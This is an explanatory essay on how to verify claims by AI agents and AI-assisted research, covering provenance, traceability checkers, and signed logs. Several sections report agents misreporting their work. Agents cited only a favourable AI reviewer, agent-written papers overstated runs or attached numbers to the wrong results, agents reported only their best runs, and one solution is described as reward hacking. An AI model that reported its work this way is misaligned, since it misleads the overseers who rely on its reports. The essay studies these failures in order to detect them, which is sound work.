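Blind reviewers would have less of a stake, but they would usually know less about the question. NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many cheap papers and announce only the acceptances. If a weak paper has a one-in-ten chance of acceptance, 20 submissions give

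$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

or an 88% chance of at least one success. "Accepted after peer review" therefore means little without the number of attempts. For AI Scientist-v2, an automated research system, that number is known: three manuscripts entered review at a 2025 workshop, and one passed the acceptance threshold.

The agents used reviews selectively. Kirgis and colleagues had told them to consult several AI reviewing tools. The agents' own review subagent never accepted a draft, but one outside tool recommended accepting early versions, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports. The AI reviewers raised many of the faults that the human judges later found, but mixed them with minor complaints. Since both papers were bad, the experiment doesn't show whether the same reviewers would have passed a good one.

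### Who discovered the enzyme system?

Outsiders can also dispute a claim while accepting the data. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 agents searched DNA sequences for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. One found short, repeating pieces of DNA beside the genes for a known enzyme and an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists adapted for gene editing. Anthropic published the results as a preprint, before any outside review.

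Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that they had not published their work, but had regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts and had shared key findings with it. Mestre is concerned that Anthropic used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, and that its biologists could not access them.

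"Claude discovered a new enzyme system" combines several claims, and the dispute affects each one differently:

- The DNA pattern exists. Mestre called his own result "essentially the same finding", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. If he is right, his objection supports this claim, because two groups have now reported the pattern.
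- The system can edit genes. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota said the results don't demonstrate this. Anthropic suggests only that it might, and says the system's function is unknown.
- Nobody knew of the system before. This is false if Mestre's account is correct, even if nobody had published a description.
- Claude found it without using the Copenhagen group's work. An outsider cannot test this without Anthropic's training records.

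Mestre has the expertise to compare the findings, but he has a stake in who gets the credit and no access to the training data. Anthropic has that access but a larger stake. An auditor with access to the training records and nothing to gain could resolve much of the last claim.

Anthropic also released a comment from Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, who found the repeated DNA "genuinely intriguing" and worth further investigation. His comment is a view about what to study next and doesn't verify any of the four claims.

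### "Officially graded"

The organizers of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, have their own graders and marking scheme. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reported that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had announced perfect scores by their AI systems at the 2026 contest. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks.

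According to NDTV, Xiaohongshu said that companies received the problems after the students had taken the exam and had to submit answers within a time limit. It also said that it had barred human intervention and had sent its system's solutions to the organizers for grading. This account comes from the company, so it is weaker evidence than a statement from the organizers would be.

The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed that Google DeepMind's system had earned 35 of 42 points in 2025, but his statement reached the public through the company, which quoted him (Dawn, 2025). OpenAI claimed the same score after arranging for three former medalists to grade each proof independently, according to TRENDS MENA.

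A grade is not official just because an official grader gave it. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the 2025 closing party with laptops and asking coordinators, who help set the marks, to evaluate AI solutions on the spot. These coordinators had the expertise and no obvious stake, but they were not using the official method, in which coordinators follow a confidential marking scheme and discuss scripts with one another to keep the marks consistent. *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post about the contest, says that calling AI solutions evaluated this way "officially graded" is misleading at best.

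A grader can tell from a written solution whether a proof is correct, but not how many attempts preceded it or whether a person helped. TRENDS MENA reports that the 2025 organizers could not verify how much computing power the companies had used. Even if the 2026 organizers confirmed all 42 of Xiaohongshu's points, the company's statement about human intervention would need separate evidence.

The grade also applies only to the system that produced the proofs. The Xiaohongshu laboratory behind the entry says it used a branch of its model in a custom harness that repeatedly generated, evaluated and improved proofs. van Weelie (2026) notes in *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* that the laboratory released a different version in August, although some coverage credited the released model with the score.

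### How closely do people review agents' code?

Those results attracted attention because they were surprising. Most agents' work gets much less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests, which are proposed changes to code, at 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By the end of the period studied, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use.

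People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no traces of AI use. The rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for much of it. Among "fleet operators", a group with especially strong signs of automation, the rate fell below 30%, or to about 40% in repositories that stayed active throughout. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI use, so agents can't explain all of the difference.

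Two other studies report different but compatible findings on how much attention agents' code gets. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests made by a person together with an AI closed without explicit review. Developers who owned little of a project's code got such changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than human ones, even though agents' pull requests also merged faster. Both findings can hold because comments are not the same as formal reviews, and because a few heavily discussed pull requests can raise the average. If seven of ten pull requests get no comments and three get ten each, the average is three.

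These studies record whether people reviewed the code, but not how many faults they caught. They count an approval clicked after ten seconds the same as a review in which someone ran the program. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports fewer human comments per thousand lines of code, which suggests declining attention but could also mean that the code needed fewer corrections. A company could measure detection directly by putting known faults into its review queue and counting how many its reviewers found, much as Song did with models. A second reviewer would also help measure consistency, since METR's maintainers approved only 68% of human changes that their projects had once accepted.

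### What a stable revert rate can hide

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company with a mandate to double its output. At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, pull requests per developer had risen to 1.8 times their earlier number. If review time per developer had stayed the same, each pull request would have received about 56% as much review time as before ($1/1.8$). The company kept pace by bypassing human reviewers with AI review and automatic approval. AI-written pull requests that people did review took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

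Quality may have held up anyway. The share of pull requests that the company merged hardly changed. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, rose to 1.4 times their previous number per developer, while pull requests rose to 1.8 times theirs. Reverts therefore fell by about 22% as a share of all pull requests ($1.4/1.8 \approx 0.78$).

This is some evidence against a collapse in quality, since a flood of obviously broken code would probably have caused more reverts. The merge rate is much weaker evidence, because the company had changed the review that decides what gets merged. The revert rate has a similar problem. Let $d$ be the share of changes with a serious fault, $c$ the share of those faults that somebody notices, and $v$ the share of noticed faults that developers handle with a revert instead of a further fix. If developers revert only faulty changes, then

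$$\text{revert share} = d \times c \times v$$

Suppose 10% of changes are faulty, and developers notice half of the faults and revert 40% of those. The revert share is 2%. Faults then rise to 13% of changes, but developers notice only 30% of them because fewer people read the code, and still revert 40% of those. The revert share falls to 1.56%, the same 22% drop, although the code has become worse. These invented values show why interpreting the revert rate requires an independent measure of $c$.

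*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* acknowledges that both measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Developers may also have used AI more often for safer changes, which would lower the revert rate for AI-written code even if AI did not make the code safer.

### What an outsider needs to challenge a result

A skeptic can do little to test a claim with only a score or a revert rate. Tiltack, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable*, propose a publication record that would let outsiders test it. They call a claim independently challengeable if an outsider can use the record to reconstruct and contest the claim's basis and later status, without needing the producer to supply anything missing.

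A published claim can appear well supported and approved even though nobody checked it in that form. This can happen even when every document is genuine. For example, an editor approves a claim, and somebody then strengthens its wording. The evidence, analysis and approval still refer to the old wording, while the public page leaves out a limitation.

Tiltack and colleagues set six obligations. The table applies them to an imagined record of a perfect Olympiad score.

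| Obligation | What the record would contain | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The submitted proofs and the mark for each | A mark that belongs to a different proof |
| Runs and artifacts | Every run the rules require, with its outputs | A required run is missing |
| Measurement disclosure | The computing power used, or a plain "not measured" | A blank that readers take for a satisfactory result |
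| Human authorization | Who approved this exact announcement | The person approved earlier wording |
| Match with the public page | The model version and harness, as readers see them | The page names the released model instead |
| Later history | Linked challenges, corrections and withdrawals | A new page silently replaces the old one |

For each obligation, a checker returns a result much like Krausz's "verified", "contradicted" or "indeterminate", and publication requires the equivalent of "verified" on all six. A famous grader therefore could not make up for a missing run. An honest statement that nobody measured something can satisfy the disclosure obligation, but a blank field cannot.

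The proposal by Tiltack and colleagues is still at an early stage. They designed the protocol before they assembled the literature on the problem, and they acknowledge that the requirements may partly reflect that design. They tested the protocol largely in-house, and nobody has evaluated it in ordinary publishing. They also have no direct evidence of how often approvals refer to outdated wording.

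A complete record of checks can include bad judgments. Tiltack and colleagues cite a study in which a checker in commercial use accepted 291 of 302 answers labeled as unsupported. A simpler method accepted only 41, though it also accepted fewer supported answers. Recording exactly which answers the first checker approved would not have improved its judgments, but it would have let an outsider find and contest the bad ones.

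An outsider can contest only what the record includes. Under the protocol, a checker can confirm that every required field has an entry but cannot discover an influence that nobody declared. For example, a record of the enzyme search could list every prompt, database and agent without showing whether Claude had learned anything from the Copenhagen group's work.

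## Can a reported result be traced to the work that produced it?

A record helps an outsider contest a result only if it connects the result to the work that produced it. Provenance is the recorded history that links a claim to the run, inputs and actor it came from. For a number in an agent's report, provenance links the number to a result file, the file to the run that wrote it, and the run to the code and data it used.

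Suppose the shop's agent replays 1,000 past returns through the refund code, once with the old version and once with the new. It reports: "With the new code, 2.4% of returns got a wrong refund." PROV, a vocabulary that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, describes such a history with three basic terms:

- An entity is a thing, such as the sentence in the report, a result file, a version of the code or the table of past returns.
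- An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. Each replay is an activity.
- An agent bears responsibility for an activity. This is broader than "AI agent" and also covers the engineer who ordered the replay.

Standard relations connect the terms. The result file "was generated by" a replay, which "used" the code and the table of returns and "was associated with" the AI agent that started it. *Soei* (2026), a design for recording the work of several software agents, builds its evidence graph from these relations. Each link the system inferred carries a confidence value and the logged events behind it, so a reader can see why the link is there.

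The agent's files contain three relevant numbers:

| File | Entry | Value |
|---|---|---|
| `old_code.json` | `wrong_refund_rate` | 0.024 |
| `new_code.json` | `wrong_refund_rate` | 0.031 |
| `timing.log` | Duration of one step, in seconds | 2.4 |

A search for the reported 2.4% finds two matches, 0.024 and a 2.4 in the timing log, but neither supports the claim. The 0.024 is the rate for the old code. The rate for the new code is 3.1%, so the agent's change made refunds worse. A reader who follows the chain to the replay of the new code will see this, but one who only confirms that the number exists will approve the report.

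### Why agents' research papers failed an integrity check

In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, in fields from quantum computing to plasma physics. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed unpublished directions for the follow-ups and set the conditions a good paper must meet. The agents received the original code and data, had no time limit, and knew the conditions in advance. The conditions included rules of conduct, for example that a paper's numbers must be traceable to its logs.

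GPT-6 Astra judged each of the 135 papers four times for integrity, completeness and scientific standard. No paper passed on all three, and 114 failed on integrity. The 21 that passed on integrity came from only three agents. GPT-6 Astra, which was also the judge, had the most with 11 of its 15 papers, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 4.

Lee and colleagues describe the 114 papers as not honest, but a paper failed if it missed a single integrity criterion. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, went through all 540 judgments criterion by criterion. The papers met about 80% of the 2,376 integrity criteria that counted, although 84% of the papers failed. Some kinds of criterion failed far more often than others:

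| What the criterion checked | Share failed |
|---|---|
| The paper describes the code accurately | 52% |
| Numbers trace to recorded results | 38% |
| The paper discloses what the agent held fixed | 32% |
| The agent did the work it claims | 26% |
| The agent did not report results selectively | 5% |
| The agent did not write results directly into the code | 1% |

In typical failures, a paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, or ten repetitions when the agent had run nine. The agent had done something close to what it described. Yang and colleagues found similar overstated reports of work in software development.

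### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then labeled 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 claims. The agents' files supported 158 of them. For 47 others, the value appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and for 6 the labelers found no source. The sample deliberately included many claims that an automatic checker had approved. After correction for this, about 81% of unsupported numbers appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run.

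One paper reported an error of 0.045 for its proposed method, but the matching entry was a standard deviation from another experiment. Another credited its method with a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the baseline it was supposed to improve on. A third reported that a quantum circuit grew by a factor of 1.57, but the only match was a line recording that one step took 1.57 seconds.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the typical failure in this benchmark is misattribution rather than fabrication. The four-in-five figure alone can't establish that, because the files contain so many numbers. When the researchers shifted real claims by a few units in the last digit, about 88% of the altered values still matched something in the files. Invented numbers would therefore often match something, and a labeler would put them in the "wrong source" group. The altered values were close to real results,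 though, so entirely invented ones might match less often. Cases like the baseline's score, where the number belongs to a closely related result, are stronger evidence. An agent might also have computed some of the six numbers that had no source but never saved them.

Someone relying on a result can't confirm a number just by finding it somewhere in the files, whether the agent invented the number or misplaced it. A check that looked for the value anywhere in the files accepted 87% of the unsupported claims in one sample and 95% in the other.

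### A checker that compares context

To do better, Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that uses no language model and always returns the same result for the same files. It works in five steps:

1. It extracts numbers with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent from the paper, and keeps those with at least two significant digits. It stores the surrounding words, or the row label, column header and caption if the number is in a table.
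2. It collects candidate sources from result files and logs. It ignores the paper, code and notes, since a number that the agent typed there is not evidence that an experiment produced it.
3. It keeps the candidates whose value rounds to the reported number and sets aside those from bulk data.
4. It scores how well the words around each candidate match the words around the claim.
5. It repeats the search for ten nearby decoy values. For 0.4583, these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593 in steps of 0.0002, leaving out 0.4583 itself.

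If $C$ is the set of words around the claim and $E$ the set around a candidate, the context score is

$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

The numerator counts shared words, and the denominator keeps long, generic descriptions from matching everything. The checker certifies a claim if its best candidate scores at least 0.12 and no decoy scores as high. The decoys guard against coincidental matches. If a file contains so many similar numbers that 0.4581 would have matched equally well, a match for 0.4583 is weak evidence of where the number came from.

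In one paper, an agent reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The checker matched this to a value of 0.87487 named `half_chain_entropy_bits`, with a score of 0.38, and certified the claim. Another reported result, 0.1000, had 24 matches, but the checker did not certify it because the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11.

The checker would certify the shop's false claim. With common words removed, the claim contains "new", "code", "returns", "wrong" and "refund". The entry for the old code contains "old", "code", "wrong", "refund" and "rate". They share three of seven different words, so the score is $3/(\sqrt{7}\sqrt{5}) \approx 0.51$. None of the decoys, which range from 1.4% to 3.4%, matches anything in the files, so the decoys don't block the claim. Only "new" and "old" distinguish the right source from the wrong one, and the score gives them no more weight than any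 other word.

### What a certificate is worth

The checker certified 85 of the 211 labeled claims, and 78 of those 85 were traceable (92%, 95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). The rate was similar on submissions that the researchers had set aside until the checker's rules were final, where 27 of 29 certified claims were traceable.

It certified only about 23% of the real claims in those submissions, after correction for the sampling. Of the 126 labeled claims that it did not certify in either sample, 80 were traceable. It missed some because their sentences reported several numbers at once, which diluted the match, and others because a log line with a vague label outranked the right entry. A missing certification therefore does not show that a claim is false, and in Krausz's vocabulary such a claim is indeterminate, not contradicted.

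Alfaqeeh and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 5.5 to label the same claims, giving it the labeling guide, each claim's context and the checker's three best candidates.

| | Checker | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable claims accepted, of 158 | 49% | 95% |
| Other claims accepted, of 53 | 13% | 36% |
| Acceptance multiplies the odds of traceability by | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| Non-acceptance multiplies them by | 0.58 | 0.08 |

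The last two rows are calculated from the first two, and they are rough because the sample over-represents claims that the checker certified. Acceptance by the checker is a better reason to trust a number than acceptance by the model, but rejection by the model is a much better reason to doubt one. The methods also work well together, since 52 of the 129 claims not used for tuning passed both, and 51 of those were traceable.

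Two of the paper's own authors assigned the labels without seeing the checker's verdicts. On 48 claims that both labeled, they agreed 93.8% of the time after one had corrected four labels that broke the written rules. A certificate also doesn't show that the experiment was sound, because the number may come from exactly the run described even if that run used the wrong data.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that agents insert numbers from result files automatically instead of retyping them. The shop's agent could still have inserted the number from `old_code.json`, but the link would show which file the number came from.

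### The judge's verdict depends on the judge

When the researchers ran the checker across the benchmark, it certified an average of 76% of the claims in GPT-6 Astra's papers, 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's and between 8% and 17% in those of the other seven agents. It covered only 99 papers, mostly because many of the others had files that were too large. Only four of the 99 were Astra's.

The official judge rated Claude Opus 5.5's integrity about as highly as Sol's, but the checker certified only 14% of Opus's numbers. Only two or three of the judge's criteria for each paper concerned tracing numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that Opus reported its headline numbers correctly but that many of its other numbers were hard to trace, though they say testing this would require more labels.

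Claude Opus 5.5 also judged 30 of the papers under the same rubric, in a different harness. It passed 12 on integrity, while the official judge had passed 6. The difference on individual criteria was much smaller. On average, Claude failed 5.4 percentage points fewer of them per paper. A paper fails if it misses any one criterion, so a slightly more lenient judge can pass many more papers.

Both judges ranked the OpenAI agents first, the Anthropic agents second and the open-weight agents third. The second judge was most lenient toward Anthropic's agents, which could reflect a bias toward its own developer, but the difference between developers was not statistically significant. Each judge's own results were highly consistent, so running either one again would not have revealed the disagreement. Human experts have not settled the disputed criteria, so it is unclear which judge is more accurate.

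### Which checks need a model?

In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), a program checks numerical claims and a separate checker handles interpretations, because a program can't decide in general whether a passage supports an interpretation. In the paper's example about household finances, the program compares the claim that a savings goal is $20,000 with the stored value. The claim that one-off purchases caused February's overspending goes to the separate checker, which sees only the claim and the cited passage. If the system can't retrieve a source, it rejects the claim without checking it and returns the reason.

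Kadaboina sorts claims into four types by what they rest on:

- Measurement: the checker fetches the record and compares the field.
- Citation: it fetches the source and checks the quoted excerpt.
- Inference: it replays the reasoning from the stated premises.
- Analogy: it recomputes the similarity to the earlier case.

Checks of measurements and citations are deterministic, meaning that the same claim and source always give the same result. Checks of inferences and analogies are deterministic only if they use a deterministic tool, such as a theorem prover. A commercial language model may give a different result when the check is repeated, even at its least random setting. An auditor can repeat a check made with such a model and compare the verdicts, but can't expect to reproduce the original one.

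Kadaboina tested the rules for handling claims with a model checker, a program that explores every state a design can reach, and found no violations in 38,563 states. One of the rules is that the system never both suppresses a claim and shows it to a user. This is good evidence that the design follows its rules, but it doesn't measure how often a "verified" claim is true. The design also assumes honest sources. If someone publishes an invented laboratory value at an address they control, the measurement check will confirm that the claim matches it.

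An inferred chain can be wrong, so it should be possible to rebuild it. *LEDGER* (2026) stores the messages, tool calls, results and file references from a coding agent's session unchanged, and builds a separate graph of evidence and work steps on top of them. Each part of the graph can point back to the original records, so a reviewer can distinguish what the system captured from what it inferred later. The prototype captured Codex sessions.

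### Runs that are missing from the record

A fully traceable result can still be misleading. If the shop's agent replays the returns ten times with different settings and reports only the best run, the reported number still traces to a real run of the right code. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite Epoch AI's study *InnovationEval*, in which agents trained many near-identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset and barely mentioned the selection. Little of the claimed improvement remained after the evaluator removed the selection that the rules did not allow.

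Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, therefore separate two questions. Sufficiency asks whether someone can recompute a claim from the evidence that remains. Coverage asks whether that evidence includes every run that was supposed to take place. They define sufficiency precisely. Let $\tau$ be everything that happened in a run, $c(\tau)$ the true value of a claim and $\phi_E(\tau)$ the evidence kept. The evidence is sufficient if, for any two possible runs,

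$$\phi_E(\tau_1) = \phi_E(\tau_2) \;\Rightarrow\; c(\tau_1) = c(\tau_2)$$

For a result to be traceable, if two runs leave the same evidence, the claim must be true of both or false of both. A log that contains only "24 wrong refunds" can't support a reported error rate of 2.4%, because the log would be the same after 1,000 returns (2.4%) or 2,000 (1.2%).

The paper's example is a simulated market in which software agents sell hotel rooms. It defines 12 claims, such as the seller's profit and whether two versions of the experiment differed only in the intended way. A transcript with the final outcome was not enough to check any of them, because it omitted details such as the buyer's private valuation. The full receipt was enough to check all 12 because it was designed to be.

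To allow coverage to be checked, the experimenter commits to a list of planned runs before starting. When Zhu and Chang removed the last receipt in a test with 30 runs, the verifier returned "inconclusive" for coverage. When they instead withheld the private valuations, coverage still passed, but the economic claims became inconclusive. The receipts added about 0.02% to the model's running time.

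The verifier also recomputed the results of 1,392 older records exactly. For 600 records from scripted sellers, it replayed the whole transaction. For the other 792, mostly from language-model sellers, it started from the recorded offer because calling the model again might produce a different one. It reproduced all five verdicts from an earlier manual audit and detected all 11 faults that Zhu and Chang had designed. These tests show that the program follows its specification, but it might still miss faults introduced by a hostile operator. Receipts also can't reveal trials that an operator ran before committing to the list.

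### Checking the finished work as well as the record

A transcript alone can't confirm an outcome, as in the flight-booking example, so *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also checks the delivered files. The system breaks an agent's work into claims, determines what each requires, runs the checks and stores the results. Language models propose the claims and checks, run the checks and review the evidence. A conventional program then computes the verdict by fixed rules, so no model can award a pass directly.

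Two of the rules address problems from earlier sections. One lets the model that writes the acceptance requirements see the task but not the agent's work or its account of that work, so the agent can't reduce the goal to "the provided tests pass". The other requires at least some of the evidence used to verify the final result to come from the delivered files or environment, not just the transcript.

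Sun and colleagues tested the system on 445 recorded Terminal-Bench runs, five for each of 89 tasks. The system had to choose the best run for each task. The choice mattered for only 36 tasks, because all five runs passed or all five failed on the rest. The system chose a passing run for 30 of the 36. A verifier that used the same model to score transcripts did so for 24, and that method's best published result, with another model, corresponds to about 28.

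The scoring may favor the new system because a task counted as a success if any of the runs tied for first had passed. The new system has only five possible verdicts, so ties are more likely than with fine-grained scores.

The six failures show what still depends on the models' judgment. In two, the system verified bad work because its requirements relied on files the agent had left behind. In another two, it rejected the only good run after reading one clause of the task too literally. In the last two, the decisive check could not run in the test environment.

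The system also found a fault that the benchmark had missed. A task asked for a fast program to compute a property of a matrix, and one agent's solution passed. The verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found one, with entries around $10^{23}$, on which the solution broke the task's stated condition. The benchmark had tested correctness on only one random matrix of each size. Sun and colleagues call the failure reward hacking, but it could equally be an ordinary rounding bug in a program written for speed. They kept the failing input, so anyone can rerun it.

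The designs differ in how much they leave to a model or to human judgment:

| Source | What a program decides | What needs judgment or inference | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfaqeeh and colleagues | Value match, context score, decoys | Nothing during the check | 78 of 85 certified claims traceable |
| Kadaboina | Measurements and citations | Some inferences and analogies | No rule violations in 38,563 states |
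| *LEDGER* | Capture of the session's records | The graph built from them | Capture of Codex sessions |
| Zhu and Chang | Recomputed claims, missing runs | Which evidence each claim needs, set in advance | 1,392 records replayed, 11 of 11 designed faults found |
| Sun and colleagues | The final verdict | Claims, requirements, choice of checks, review of evidence | Right choice on 30 of 36 tasks |

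### When the evidence itself misleads

All these designs trace a claim back to recorded evidence, such as a result file or a tool's response. But a tool's response can be misleading even when the record is complete. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) reports an example from a research assistant that searches a historical archive of 17,807 documents for the Pilsudski Institute in New York. A search for the year 1920 returned "Found 20 document(s)" when the archive had 4,772 matches. The tool fetched at most 20 documents, and its response didn't mention the limit.

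An agent that reports "the archive has 20 documents from 1920" can cite a real tool response from the right search, and a checker that compares the claim with the response will find that they match.

Jeffries studied four omissions of this kind in 40 test cases, ten for each type. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered questions based on either a misleading response or a clear one that described the same result, for a total of 1,200 runs. The middle two columns show the share of answers that contained a false or unsupported claim, counting only the 32 cases he had not used to refine the grading. For the last column, he wrote one false answer for each case and had three models check it, first against the misleading response and then against the clear one.

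| What the response left out | Overclaims, misleading response | Overclaims, clear response | Verdicts that accepted a false answer, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool searched only part of the text | 100% | 8% | 30, then 0 |
| More documents matched than it listed | 62% | 0% | 30, then 0 |
| The page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% | 30, then 0 |
| Which numbering system an identifier belonged to | 100% | 94% | 18, then 14 |

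For the first three omissions, each of the three models accepted all 30 false answers when given the misleading tool response and rejected all 30 when given the clear one. The answers were the same both times, so the wording of the tool's response caused all 90 reversals.

Asking the checkers a better question did not help by itself. Jeffries took 46 false answers that agents had written and varied both the question and the evidence. The table gives the share of verdicts that accepted the false answers.

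| Question to the checker | Tool response only | With the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

A checker that has only the information the agent had can't discover the missing documents. Even a checker given the missing facts may still approve an answer that agrees with the tool's response, if it is asked only whether the response supports the answer. Using a second model from another developer would not solve this, since both models would read the same text.

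The high rates come from a deliberately hard test. Jeffries built the cases around known defects, and the agents had to answer from one response without searching further. The clear responses also contained instructions, such as not to tell the user that a term was absent, so the improvement does not come from the added facts alone. At least one misleading response did more than omit information. The tool had searched only the first million characters of a transcript, but its response included a statement that the agent could report the term as absent from the transcript.

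The remedy is to compare each tool's response with what its code did. Jeffries wrote instructions for a coding agent to do this, and two agents each found both of the already known defects that remained in the archive's software. Together they reported twelve more, including a search that retrieved five results but showed three. The same instructions also helped find a misleading response in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent system, and its maintainers accepted a fix.

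Clearer wording barely helped agents tell the identifiers apart. They kept presenting document numbers as scan numbers even when the response labeled them. Almost every document number in the archive was also a valid scan number for an unrelated page, so a mistaken lookup returned that page instead of an error. Jeffries concludes that the software has to enforce the distinction, for example by refusing a document number where it expects a scan number.

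## What do signatures, hashes and logs prove about a check?

A record of a check is useful only if nobody can change it undetected. In the refund example, the test service reported on 6 October that all 212 tests passed for commit 4e1c9a7. An engineer who reads the report a week later may wonder whether the code or the report has changed, and whether anyone has removed reports of earlier runs. Cryptographic methods can expose many such changes, but they can't show that the original report was correct.

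### From a digest to a public log

The test service first computes a digest of the code it tested. The common method SHA-256 produces 64 characters whatever the size of the file, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same digest. If the agent changes `>=` to `>` after the test, the digest of the new code won't match the one in the report. The commit name 4e1c9a7 gives some of the same protection, because Git, the usual program for tracking versions of code, computes commit names as digests. But a record should contain the full digest, because seven characters allow only about 268 million values, few enough for an attacker to find a second version with the same short name.

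Someone who can edit both the code and the report can still replace the code and its digest together. A digital signature makes this much harder. The test service keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature from the text of its report, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the text. The signed report is an attestation, a signed statement by an identified party about something it did or observed. If the agent changes "211 passed" to "212 passed", the signature no longer matches, and the agent can't make a new one without the private key.

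The signature shows that someone with the test service's key signed this text. It doesn't show that the text is true or that the engineer has received every report. Suppose the service tested the same commit three times:

| Entry | Time | Result for commit 4e1c9a7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13:58 | 211 passed, 1 failed |
| 2 | 14:05 | 210 passed, 2 failed |
| 3 | 14:12 | 212 passed, 0 failed |

Anyone who saw all three reports would suspect that the fix works only some of the time. But each report has its own valid signature, so the agent can hand over the third and leave out the others.

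A hash chain links the entries so that a gap shows. For each entry $e_i$, the service computes

$$h_i = H(e_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

where $H$ computes a digest, $\|$ joins two pieces of text, and $h_0$ is empty. Deleting or changing entry 2 changes the input to $h_3$, so the stored $h_3$ no longer matches. The chain doesn't protect its own end, though. If someone deletes entry 3, the first two entries still form a valid chain. Someone who controls the whole log can also change entry 1 and recompute every digest after it. The engineer can detect either change only by comparing the log with a copy of $h_3$ from before the change.

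Checking an early entry against the latest digest of a chain takes every later entry as well. A Merkle tree, which combines the digests in pairs until a single root remains, needs much less. For four entries A to D, the root is

$$H\big(\,H(H(A)\,\|\,H(B))\;\|\;H(H(C)\,\|\,H(D))\,\big)$$

To prove that C is in the tree, the service supplies $H(D)$ and the combined digest of A and B. The engineer computes $H(C)$, combines it with those two digests and compares the result with the root, without reading A, B or D. Eight digests are enough to show that any one of 212 test results is in the tree, and 20 are enough for a million. The tree makes it possible to detect changes to the entries it includes, but not results that were never added.

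What a hash tree's root proves also depends on how the tree handles an odd number of entries. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026), a proposed format for records of agents' sessions, pairs the leftover entry with itself, so the lists A, B, C and A, B, C, C have the same root. Krausz forbids self-pairing because it produces identical roots, and instead moves the leftover digest up a level unchanged.

The last step is to give the records to someone else, such as a log operator. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in an architecture called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). The test service sends each signed report to the operator, which checks the signature, checks the report against its own admission policy, adds the report to an append-only log and returns a signed receipt.

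*CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) defines the receipts. One kind proves that an entry is in the log, using the Merkle method above. Another proves that a log still begins with all the entries of an earlier, shorter version. In the paper's example, six digests are enough to prove this for a log that grew from 20 entries to 104.

With such a log, the test service can't withdraw entry 2 after registering it. If the operator removes the entry, it can no longer give the second kind of proof to anyone who kept an earlier root. If the operator shows different logs to different people, they can find out by comparing roots. But the test service can still run the tests and never submit the result. Birkholz and colleagues advise relying parties to reject statements that lack a receipt. This stops the agent from presenting an unregistered pass,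 but it doesn't reveal an unregistered failure. To reveal one, the service would have to number its runs or register each run before it starts, much as Zhu and Chang commit to a list of planned runs.

### A signed verification record

Krausz applies signatures to the outcome of a check. The checker issues a signed record, and the agent's software must read it before the agent may act. For the refund fix, a record might contain:

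| Part of the record | Refund example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Digest of "Commit 4e1c9a7 refunds only the returned item when a customer returns one of three" |
| Outcome | Verified |
| Confidence | 0.91 |
| Adversarial probing | The claim withstood it |
| Rule | The name of a published decision rule, and its digest |
| Evidence | Address, retrieval time and digest of the test log and of the shop's refund policy |
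| Decision | Act |

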